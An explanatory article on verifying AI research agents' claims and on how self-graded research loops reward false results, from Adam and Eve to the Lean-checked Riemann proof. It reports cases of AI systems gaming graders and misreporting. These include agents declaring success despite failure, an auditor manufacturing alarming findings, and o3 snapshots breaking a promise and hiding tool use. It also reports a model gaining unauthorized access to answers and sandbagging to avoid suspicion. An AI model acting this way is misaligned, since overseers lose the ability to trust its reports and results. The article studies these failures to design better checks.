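# Verifying scientific claims made by AI systems and grounding the feedback that automated research learns from

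## What has to be checked in a scientific claim made by an AI system

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out one or more steps of scientific research, choosing its own next action as it works. Most now run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and can write code and operate other software. Some agents only propose hypotheses, while others go from an idea to a finished paper. Verifying their work means finding out whether each claim in the paper is true, rests on work that took place, and is new. A claim here is a single checkable statement, whether a citation, a number, a description of method or a conclusion.

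A full run usually starts with a person, who states the problem, supplies the data and decides what counts as success. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that people did all of this even in the best-known AI discoveries in drugs and materials. The agent then searches and summarizes the literature, proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, reads the output, and often revises the idea and tries again. It later picks the results to report and drafts the manuscript, sometimes with a second model as critic. Each step builds on the output of the previous one, much of which is the agent's own notes.

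### From robot scientists to paper-writing agents

Machines ran research loops well before language models. In late 2005 a group at Aberystwyth University commissioned Adam, a "robot scientist" that studied yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but not which genes encoded them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam looked for yeast genes that resembled the genes for the same enzymes in other organisms, and each match became a hypothesis. Adam then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to deduce which nutrients should change the growth of a strain lacking the gene. Robotic arms set up the cultures, plate readers measured their growth, and the software compared the measurements with the predictions. Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12. Its builders checked three of these by hand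 and found support in the literature for six more.

Adam's records matter as much here as its discoveries. King, Liakata and colleagues (2011), in *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, counted 9,312 units of research in its machine-readable log, nested ten levels deep. A reader can follow the log from the whole investigation down to one replicate of one test of one compound, with more than 300 readings attached. The software had to state every hypothesis and plan explicitly before the robots could act on it, so nobody had to write this up afterwards.

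Adam's successor, Eve, screened drug compounds and stored its experiments in the same thorough way. Eve's yeast tests suggested that TNP-470, an anti-cancer compound, blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. In *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) ran a separate test on the enzyme itself and found that the parasite's version was about 1,000 times more sensitive to the compound than the human one.

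In 2024, language-model systems began to produce whole papers. The first well-known one, The AI Scientist, covered idea generation, code, analysis, writing and a simulated peer review (King, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). These systems did not keep the kind of record that Adam did. In many of them, a model drafted the manuscript straight from the agents' outputs, and Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues note in *ScientistOne* (2026) that nothing in such designs ensured that a reported number could be traced to a particular run. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 research systems, 22 of them from the language-model era. They found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or the execution traces needed to repeat a run.

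Part of the difference is scope. Adam's hypotheses all paired a gene with an enzyme, and this fixed form made them easy to log. A language model can state any hypothesis in ordinary prose, which makes it much more useful but also makes its claims harder to tie to evidence.

### Why checking is now the scarce step

By the end of 2026, agents produce results with little effort. The astronomer Barnes (2026) writes in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that they produce thousands of lines of working code in minutes, while a person can take days or weeks to validate them. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) cite OpenAI's October 2026 release of hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model and argue that the effort of re-checking is what now limits AI-assisted research.

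Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) had made the general case for verification a year earlier, in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. By verification they mean testing a hypothesis against scientific knowledge, whether theory or data. They argue that scientists used to derive hypotheses slowly, from theory and experience, so few reached the testing stage and most of those were plausible. Generative models produce hypotheses in large numbers, often with no connection to established theory, but testing still depends on experts and experiments and has not sped up to match. More hypotheses therefore do not bring more discoveries, and the surplus may even slow science down by delaying tests of good ideas. Weak hypotheses are also hard to spot by inspection, since many formulas can fit the same data and only some of them are meaningful.

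Training models on problems with checkable answers does not necessarily make them reliable. Such training usually rewards the final answer and ignores the steps, and models sometimes reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning.

Cornelio and colleagues' argument is conceptual. They measure no backlog, and their examples of serious scientific errors are human ones, such as the astronomer Walter Adams's flawed confirmation in 1924 of a prediction of general relativity. Later evidence mostly supports their argument, but the severity of the bottleneck depends heavily on the field. In mathematics, a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, finishes within seconds. Bisht and colleagues observe that for a new material, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and yields only a proxy for stability, while an attempt to make the substance can take months and its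 results still need interpretation. OpenAI could attach machine-checkable versions to many of its October proofs, but chemists have no equivalent.

Medvedev and colleagues tried to apply the mathematicians' solution to science. Their agents wrote scientific arguments as formal proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, and a person approved the assumptions. Two agents each solved four small problems, such as calculating when a cup of coffee will cool to 60 °C. The person never had to read more than 97 lines of a proof, though the longest proof had 428. This reduces the reading substantially, but these are toy problems, and in real research it is harder for the person to judge whether the assumptions describe the world.

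Peer review developed on the assumption that journals could question authors and, if necessary, punish them. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) argues that autonomous agents break that assumption.

### How an early error survives into the finished paper

In an invented example, an agent is asked to improve a model that forecasts hourly electricity demand. The baseline, the existing method that the new one has to beat, has a published average error of 100 megawatts when trained on one year of data and 95 megawatts when trained on three. While reading the literature, the agent writes "baseline error: 100 megawatts" in its notes but doesn't record that this figure is for one year of training data.

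The agent makes no further mistake in arithmetic or code. An error of 100 seems to leave room for improvement, so it proposes adding a weather component to the baseline. It trains the new model on three years of data, because that is what the folder contains, and gets an error of 95, which it counts as a 5% gain. The paper's introduction cites the error of 100, the results table lists 95 beside it, the abstract reports a 5% improvement over the baseline, and the discussion explains why weather matters. These statements are consistent with each other, but the weather component contributed nothing, and the two extra years of data account for the whole gain.

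Meng and colleagues note that a paper can be internally coherent despite an early error, because every later section reflects that error. A reviewer who looks for inconsistencies will then find none.

Errors can also enter when a plan is turned into code. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that generated code may run without a fault and still implement the wrong algorithm. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the records of three runs of AI-Scientist-v2, a paper-writing system, and found a case where the plan proposed a plug-in for the original model but the code replaced the model instead. The resulting score was real, but it did not test what the plan had set out to test.

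### Four types of claim and the evidence for each

Meng and colleagues sort a paper's claims into four types, each needing its own kind of evidence. The forecasting paper contains all four.

| Type | Example from the invented paper | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Earlier work reports a baseline error of 100 megawatts | The cited work exists, and its content agrees with the description, conditions included |
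| Number | The new method has an error of 95 megawatts | A recorded output, such as a line in an execution log, with that value for that run |
| Method | The new method adds a weather component to the baseline | The code that ran does what the description states |
| Conclusion | The new method beats the baseline by 5% | Supported claims of the other types, and sound reasoning from them to the conclusion |

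An execution log is the saved record of what code ran, with which settings, and what it returned. In the forecasting case, the log would contain the 95, so the number passes. The method passes as well. The citation is harder to check. The source exists and contains the figure of 100, so a program that only looks up references would approve it. Someone has to read the source closely enough to see the words "one year". The conclusion then fails because the two numbers, though genuine, come from unequal conditions.

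Meng and colleagues limited their scheme to types of claims that current tools can check, leaving qualitative observations and theoretical properties to expert judgment. Even with these exclusions, their audit of 75 AI-written papers found bad citations, bad numbers and misdescribed methods.

A check can also end without a verdict. Wang and colleagues separate claims that conflict with their evidence from claims whose evidence is missing, which they call unverifiable. If the forecasting agent had deleted its log, a reader would have no grounds for either believing the 95 or calling it false.

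### Re-run, replication and validation

Re-running a result means executing the same code on the same data to see whether the result reappears. Replicating it means testing the same claim with new data or an independent implementation. Validating the claim means checking whether it is true of the world, including whether the experiment measures what the conclusion is about.

Published sources use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for the same data and code, and "replicability" for studies that each gather their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main learned society in computing, used the two terms the other way round until 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Its "replicated" still requires only independently developed code and materials,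 not new data.

In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 20 published papers based on a US cancer registry. The agent wrote its own code to analyse the registry's data and reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 separate claims, with a tolerance of 5% for numbers. They call this reproduction, but the code was new, so the study falls between these definitions. Of the 420 claims that failed, 251 failed because of data problems, mostly because the original data were no longer available, and 48 because of the agent's own errors. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the original claim was false.

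A successful reproduction also has limits, because re-running the original analysis does not test whether a finding depends on the choices made in it. Liu and colleagues took the 579 findings that had been fully reproduced and varied defensible choices in the analysis, such as which patients to include. Their system flagged 55 findings as seriously sensitive to these changes. Experts reviewed ten of the flagged findings and dismissed nine of the flags, which suggests that the findings were more robust than the flags implied.

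In the forecasting case, a re-run returns 95 every time. Replication might expose the error if the replicators train both models on the same three years. Barnes proposes a six-level scale for how well researchers have tracked and repeated an agent's work, but he states that the scale does not confirm that results are accurate.

Adam predicted that a yeast gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and growth tests with 11 nutrients were consistent with this. But the gene also has a known role in regulating metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern, and Adam's model of yeast could not represent that kind of regulation. Sparkes and colleagues count the conclusion as incorrect, while allowing that the gene might do both jobs. Repeating the tests would presumably have given the same growth curves, and it was knowledge from outside the system that exposed the problem.

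### Four questions, in order

A checker can take a paper through four questions. The first three build on each other, so the order saves work.

A paper may report a result that was never obtained or an activity that never took place, which is fabrication. Logs and re-runs can help show whether the work was done. If it wasn't, the reported number needs no further analysis.

The paper has to match the record of the work. The usual fault is misattribution, in which the paper reports a real number as the result of an experiment, metric or run that did not produce it. This can happen unintentionally. Barnes describes an agent that edits the script for step 2 of a project after step 8 has already used the script's output, which leaves the final result out of date without the researcher knowing.

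*Do the results support the conclusion?* The forecasting paper meets the first two checks, but its results don't support its conclusion. Whether results support a conclusion depends heavily on what the researchers fixed in advance. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) separates exploratory runs, which can help diagnose a problem, from results obtained under a protocol approved beforehand. Only results obtained under such a protocol can support a confirmatory claim, and they can support only a narrow one until someone replicates them.

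*Is the result new?* A language model may recall a finding from the literature in its training data, or from a paper it has just retrieved, when it was supposed to derive the finding from the evidence under study. A recalled result can be true and well supported, so it can pass all the earlier checks and still not be a discovery. Only 38% of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined had a stated method for checking novelty. They treat this figure as rough because their two coders agreed less often on this point than on whether code was available.

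## Why a research loop that grades itself comes to reward false results

The evaluator in a research loop is whatever scores the results, whether a program, a model or a person. In an automated system, the evaluator is often an LLM judge, which is another large language model that reads a candidate result and returns a score. The system acts on that score without waiting for a person. LLM judges are cheap and answer in seconds, but the system under test writes most of what they read, and it can learn to write text that gets high scores.

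### How a score shapes what the system produces

A generator, the model that does the research, produces a batch of candidate results. The judge scores them, and the system uses the high-scoring ones to shape the next batch. Some systems put these results into the generator's notes as examples to build on. Others train the generator on them, usually by reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. Even a system that only picks the highest-scoring of many attempts, without learning from them, favours whatever raises the score.

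None of these steps refers to truth. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers care about, and every feature that raises it becomes more common. Truth raises the score as far as the judge can detect it, but so do large effects and confident abstracts. In the forecasting example, the agent had a 5% gain to report because it compared its model with a baseline trained on a third of the data. An agent that made a fair comparison would have had no gain to report. A judge that reads only the finished papers will probably score the paper with the 5% gain higher. After a thousand repetitions, unequal comparisons become normal, even if no model in the loop intends to deceive.

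The generator can learn to exploit the judge's errors only if they are systematic, as when the judge misses the same kind of flaw every time. If the judge instead let through a random tenth of all false results, those results would have nothing in common for the generator to imitate.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers and treats the checks as independent, meaning that a false result that has passed one check is no more likely than any other false result to pass the next.

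If a generator produces 1,000 candidate results, of which 100 are true, and the judge passes 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, then 90 true results and 180 false ones pass. The judge is useful, because a third of the results that pass are true, compared with a tenth of the candidates.

Now suppose that 300 of the 900 false results share a flaw that the judge often misses, such as an unequal baseline. The judge passes 60% of these and none of the other 600, for the same total of 180. A generator that imitates accepted results will eventually put this flaw into all its false results, and then 540 of the 900 pass. The judge has not changed, but only 14% of the results it accepts are now true. The pass rate has risen from 27% to 63%, which looks like improvement to anyone who watches only the scores.

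| Stage | True results that pass | False results that pass | True share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, at the start | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Judge alone, after the generator adapts | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Judge and outside re-run, after the generator adapts | 85.5 on average | 27 | 76% |

The last row adds a re-run by someone outside the system, which passes 95% of true results and 5% of false ones. The reason it helps so much is easiest to see in odds. A check multiplies the odds that a result is true by a simple ratio:

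odds after = odds before × (pass rate for true results ÷ pass rate for false results)

The odds that a result is true start at 1 to 9. At first, the judge multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, giving 1 to 2. After the generator adapts, the judge multiplies the starting odds by only 1.5, giving 1 to 6. The re-run then multiplies those odds by 19, giving 19 to 6, or a probability of about 76%. A judge that passed true and false results at the same rate would multiply the odds by 1, so its verdict would carry no information, however strict it looked.

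Two of the assumptions are questionable. The example keeps the number of true results at 100, although a generator that learns from accepted work might also get better at research. The generator would need to produce 250 true results per 1,000 to bring the true share back to a third. The 5% figure for the re-run is optimistic. It is reasonable for invented numbers and results that do not reappear, but a re-run would repeat the forecasting agent's unequal comparison without exposing it. If the generator drifted towards false results of that sort and the re-run passed half of them, the true share would fall to 24%.

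### Systems with a model at the gate

The early paper-writing systems used an LLM judge at this point. The AI Scientist included an automated reviewer that scored its finished papers, and its builders reported that some passed the reviewer's threshold for acceptance at a leading conference. In CycleResearcher, which Weng and colleagues released in 2024, one model wrote machine-learning papers and a second, CycleReviewer, scored them. The scores determined which papers the first model learned to imitate, and Weng and colleagues also used simulated review scores to report how good the papers were. When the same kind of score is used both to train the writer and to measure its success, a higher score could mean better research or papers better fitted to the reviewer.

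Few published systems have an outside check inside the loop. Ding and colleagues classed nine of the systems in their survey as closed loops, in which the output of one cycle starts the next without a person. In seven, the loop only repeats mechanically, and the evidence for another is its builders' own claims. The remaining system, which predates language-model agents, had an externally validated check in the loop. This count is approximate, like the survey's figure for novelty checks. Ding and colleagues also cite ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent whose builders found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it graded its own work.

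People still stop many of the failed experiments in automated research. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper with six cooperating agents, three of which failed. One agent evaluated the experiments and another decided what to do after a failure, but the second seldom ran because people ended most of the failed experiments. One recurring fault was the agents' tendency to declare success despite obvious failure. Even in the attempt that produced a paper, people had to tone down overoptimistic claims during editing.

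Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, compared an agent's reports of success with the records it left. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with prompts to reflect on and criticize its own work. It attempted eight small tasks, mostly in machine learning, and claimed success on all of them. Chen counted a claim as verified if its run existed in MLflow, a program that logs machine-learning runs, and had finished and left the required files. None of the eight claims met all three conditions.

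This evidence is weaker than it sounds because that version of the agent did not have to log anything, so the audit shows that records were missing but not whether the results were false. A second version had to keep logs, and a program looked for the evidence after each task. Two claims failed this check, and Chen counts both as hallucinations even though the program had blocked them. A third version also rejected, before execution, any plan that did not name concrete evidence. Seven tasks passed, and the new check stopped the eighth. Each version attempted each task only once, and Chen's tables are inconsistent about whether five or six tasks passed in the second version.

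One of the seven successes shows how self-grading can return, because the system helped write the standard it met. For a training task, the agent had listed eight metrics as success criteria, but its code could log only five. After the early check sent the plan back, the system cut the list to five, and the task passed with real logged values.

### What a model learns from a flawed judge

Chen's agent did not learn from its scores, but the adaptation in the worked example has been observed in a model that did. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models and report hidden bad behaviour. Like a research agent, the auditor gathers evidence and then states a finding. Rosu and Wang first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were. They also tried a yes-or-no reward on targets in which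 they had planted a behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

The trainers knew the right answers because the behaviours were planted, but this was not enough. Training worked better when the judge compared two investigations of the same target instead of scoring one alone, and when some targets had nothing to find. With half of each batch used for this kind of calibration, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and kept a score of 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. For a research loop, the equivalent of a target with nothing to find would be a dataset in which the effect is known to be absent. A generator trained without such datasets faces no penalty for always reporting a discovery.

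Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and it can happen without instructions to cheat. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with deliberate loopholes, including one involving a proxy metric and one involving self-evaluation, and reports that models often learned to exploit them. The usual defence is a monitor that flags cheating during training and lowers the reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that such monitors may work early in training but later stop detecting hacks. The penalty discourages only the hacks that the monitor catches, so the model can still learn from the ones it misses.

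### Models that side with the grader

A generator can adapt to a judge without representing it internally, because some habits score well. A model could adapt much faster by working out what earns a high score from its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs in training or in a test) and acting on that. This tendency, known as reward-seeking, is hard to detect from behavior, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

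Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of generated fictional memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code, while the company's leaders prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its own grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader. The size of the difference between the copies measures how strongly it does so. Højmark and colleagues express this difference in log-odds so that common and rare habits are comparable.

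A simpler design without the reversal had failed because its documents described only one party's preference, and models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. To test the improved method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leaders. The method identified the right party in most cases. It did worst on the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

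They then applied the method to four training snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over each other party increased from the early snapshots to the late ones. Its behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

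In a further experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. The late snapshot broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and in 9% when they described a grader that rewards honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so the difference came mainly from the documents about honesty, which made it keep its promise more often. In one transcript the model reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, made the promise, and then used the tool without mentioning it.

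Højmark and colleagues also measured models that had learned to cheat in training. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to reward-hack. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the corresponding figures were 2 and 15.

These are coding tasks and artificial conflicts, and the snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) was a first outside attempt to repeat the work. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model cannot show whether the method or the training made the difference, but it is some evidence that RL does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

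Other cases suggest what the tendency could look like in research. Højmark and colleagues cite an episode from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A judge looking for results that are too good to be true would have missed this.

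### Why the habit might spread

RL can produce high scores without any reasoning about the grader. In the extreme case, a model could memorize a good action for every training task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when RL should favor reasoning about reward over task-specific skill. In this toy model, each attempt at a task uses one approach or the other, and whichever earns more reward becomes more frequent. Both approaches improve with use, and learning on one task partly carries over to similar tasks.

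On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it scores better from the start or improves fast enough to catch up. Across many different tasks, the outcome also depends on how well each approach transfers. A trick for one kind of problem may be useless for another, but every training task has a grader to reason about. The model therefore predicts that reward-seeking will come to dominate once the variety of training tasks passes a threshold, even if it was rare at first. The rarer it was, the higher the threshold. This prediction holds only if reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly does nothing to help the reward-seeking approach.

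In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Apollo Research and collaborators from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a formal framework for how traits spread during RL. They quantified the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tested the framework on several RL pipelines. If the toy model is right about variety, a general-purpose research agent is more likely than a specialist to learn to guess what the judge will accept. Few methods work across chemistry, economics and machine learning, but an agent trained on all three can use a good guess about the judge on any problem.

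### Why more judges of the same kind help little

Adding a second judge helps much less if it makes the same errors as the first. In the worked example, before the generator adapts, the first judge passes 90 true results and 180 false ones. An independent second judge with the same error rates would pass 81 of those true results and 36 of the false ones, raising the share of passed results that are true from 33% to 69%. If the second judge were a copy of the first with a different prompt, and the same flaws got past it, it might pass 85 of the true results and 150 of the false ones, raising the share only to 36%. Each judge is equally accurate in both cases, so the smaller gain comes from the overlap in their errors.

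Such overlap could arise partly because language models learn from much of the same text, including its mistakes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling a model many times, asking how confident it is, and having a second model grade it all measure the internal state of models rather than agreement with the facts. If training has consistently taught a model an error, every sample will contain the error, and a vote among the samples will confirm it. They cite research in which models often made their reasoning worse when they tried to correct it, and in which apparent improvements vanished without outside feedback.

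Judges also tend to favour their own writing. This self-preference seems to have a simple source in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given language model. The model assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, given everything before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token given the earlier tokens))

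Here N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. A model mostly writes text to which it assigns high probability, so its own text has low perplexity. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that LLM judges scored low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written it.

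This bias puts true but surprising research results at a disadvantage. A paper with familiar phrasing and an expected conclusion should have low perplexity for most current models, not just for the one that wrote it. Switching to a judge from another company removes the bias toward text the judge wrote itself, but may leave much of the bias toward familiar phrasing and conclusions.

Debate, in which several models criticize each other's answers and revise their own, can expose a contradiction or a bad inference, but it can't supply a fact that none of the models has. If two models debated the forecasting paper, both would find "baseline error: 100 megawatts" in the agent's notes and the same figure in the paper. They could argue about whether weather matters and agree that the gain is real without ever opening the source that contains the words "one year". Their agreement would make the result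 look stronger without adding any new evidence.

### What diverse panels and critics can do

Panels can still be useful, because one reviewer may catch weaknesses that another misses. Three different LLMs and a human expert reviewed the paper from Trehan and Chopra's successful attempt for a conference. One LLM recommended strong acceptance and found no significant weaknesses. Another listed several, including missing comparisons with rival methods and doubts about calibration, and the human expert also thought the comparisons were too simple.

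Critics with a narrow task may do better still. A model that compares the method section with the code line by line does not rely on the paper's description alone, so it could catch a method that is described as a plug-in but coded as a replacement. The more such a critic looks at evidence the generator did not write, the closer it comes to an external check, meaning a test whose outcome the system under test cannot write.

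A panel of judges gives less protection when the generator learns from the panel's verdicts. If three independent judges with the original error rates all had to approve a result, they would pass about 73 true results and 7 false ones, so 91% of the approved results would be true. They would also wrongly reject 27 of the 100 true results. If the generator then adapted until each judge passed 60% of false results, about 194 false results would get through, and only 27% of the approved results would be true. A varied panel is harder to adapt to than a single judge because a flaw has to get past every member, but training selects for flaws that they all miss.

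One way around this is to stop using the judge's verdict as a reward or a filter. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), the paper behind Hu and colleagues' work, used a monitor with systematic errors. When the monitor filtered the training data or lowered the reward, models still learned to cheat. The alternative method let the model learn from flagged attempts but confined what it learned from them to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers removed after training. Flagged attempts no longer reduced the model's reward, so training did not encourage it to hide them. Removing the extra parameters reduced or ended the cheating, including cheating that the monitor had missed, and the models kept their improvement on the intended tasks.

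The main experiments used simple monitors and models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method also needs a monitor that catches at least some examples of the problem, so it has nothing to confine if, for example, no judge ever flags an unequal baseline.

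## Choosing a check the system cannot write for itself

In the forecasting example, the electricity company could provide an external check by training the agent's model and the baseline on the same three years of data, using both to forecast the next three months, and then comparing the forecasts with its meter readings for those months. The 5% gain would disappear, however well the paper explained the role of weather.

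### What makes a pass hard to fake

The company's test is hard to fake partly because someone other than the agent produces the outcome. A test that an agent writes for its own code lacks this protection, even if it runs automatically, because the agent can leave out cases its code gets wrong. Ding and colleagues describe systems that generate tasks together with the programs that grade them. Testing this way takes far fewer resources, but they point out that such grading cannot be fully independent.

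The agent must also have no access to the evaluator or the answers. An agent that can change the files behind its score may find that easier than improving its forecasts, so designers usually run the evaluator in a separate, protected environment and return only the score. Future meter readings make good hidden answers because nobody has them yet, whereas older answers tend to leak. Ding and colleagues cite GSM1k, a re-creation of a popular set of school mathematics problems, on which models' accuracy was up to 8% lower than on the original. They also cite work on agents that found a benchmark's answers on the web during the test.

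Other people should be able to repeat the check. If the company publishes its readings afterwards, anyone can recompute the two errors without trusting the company's staff. But the test can't be reused after that, because the next agent can train on the published readings.

Finally, faking a pass should be harder than earning one. Three months of hourly readings contain about 2,200 values, and the easiest way to match them closely is to build a good forecasting model. With only five readings, an agent could submit a thousand mediocre models and keep the one that happened to fit.

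### From formal proof to a model's opinion

Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers by whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for the system to pass without being right.

| Tier | How the check works | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal proof | A proof assistant checks every logical step | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
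| 2. Executable tests | A program runs the result on test cases or held-back data | The result works on those inputs | Other inputs, and the reason it works |
| 3. Physical measurement or simulation | An instrument or a simulator returns a value | This sample, or this simulated case, has this value | What the value means and how far it generalizes |
| 4. Source grounding | A person or program compares a statement with the source it cites | The source supports the statement | Whether the source is right |
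| 5. Proxy rewards and learned verifiers | A trained model scores the result | The result resembles work that deserved a high score | Unfamiliar cases and deliberate gaming |
| 6. Human expert judgment | A specialist examines the work | The specialist found no serious fault | Whatever the specialist could not see |
| 7. Agreement between agents, and logs | Several agents compare answers, or software records their actions | The agents agree, or the actions took place | Whether the agents share an error |
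| 8. A model's own judgment | An LLM scores the work directly | The work looks good to that model | Whether the claim is true |

An automatic test ranks above an expert because a well-written paper can mislead an expert but has no effect on a test. The checks are ranked by independence, so the order is only a rough guide to which one will catch a given error. For example, an executable test of the forecasting agent's model would miss the unequal baseline, while source grounding, two tiers lower, could expose it.

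Tier 3 combines measurements, which involve the real world, with simulators, which omit whatever their builders left out. Many agents now replace slow simulators with surrogates, which are models trained to imitate them. Some scientific models also output confidence values, such as a protein-structure model's value for each amino acid. Ding and colleagues put such values near the bottom of the ladder, because high confidence means only that the model was usually right about similar proteins. It does not show whether this protein is unlike anything in the training data.

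Even a human check covers only what the person can see. Ding and colleagues cite a study of a coding agent whose human supervisors saw the program's output but not its code. The agent fully completed none of its tasks, because the supervisors could not tell from the output where the faults were.

The ladder classifies checks rather than systems, and one system can need several tiers. An astronomy agent may decide that an object deserves a second look, and the follow-up observation will confirm or refute that decision, but nothing in the loop tests the agent's interpretation of the object's spectrum. Ding and colleagues warn that readers often extend the credibility of the strongest check to neighboring claims.

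### What the Lean checker established about the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

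A Lean file keeps a theorem's statement separate from its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier steps and the axioms by fixed rules. A confident tone or familiar style does not affect the check. The kernel establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms. The community still had to confirm that the statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that the code proved that statement and not a similar one, and that the kernel had not made a mistake.

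The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In ordinary notation it reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal version of the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The community then wrote a file that contained only this statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that the statement matched the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code. Without this check, an altered definition with a familiar name could have gone unnoticed in the code's 17 million lines.

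*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because Lean lets users add their own, so a proof that assumed its conclusion as an axiom would still compile.

Kernels can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent do this unasked. The usual defence is to run several kernels written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner had just built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche and several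 other checkers accepted the Riemann proof. They checked an exported copy with no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland and Rubinstein (2026) both ran their checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had found the proof. This would be a serious conflict of interest if the check had been an LLM judge's opinion. It matters little here because anyone can download the exported proof and run con-leche on it, which takes under four minutes on a large server.

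### Why people still have to read the statement

No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

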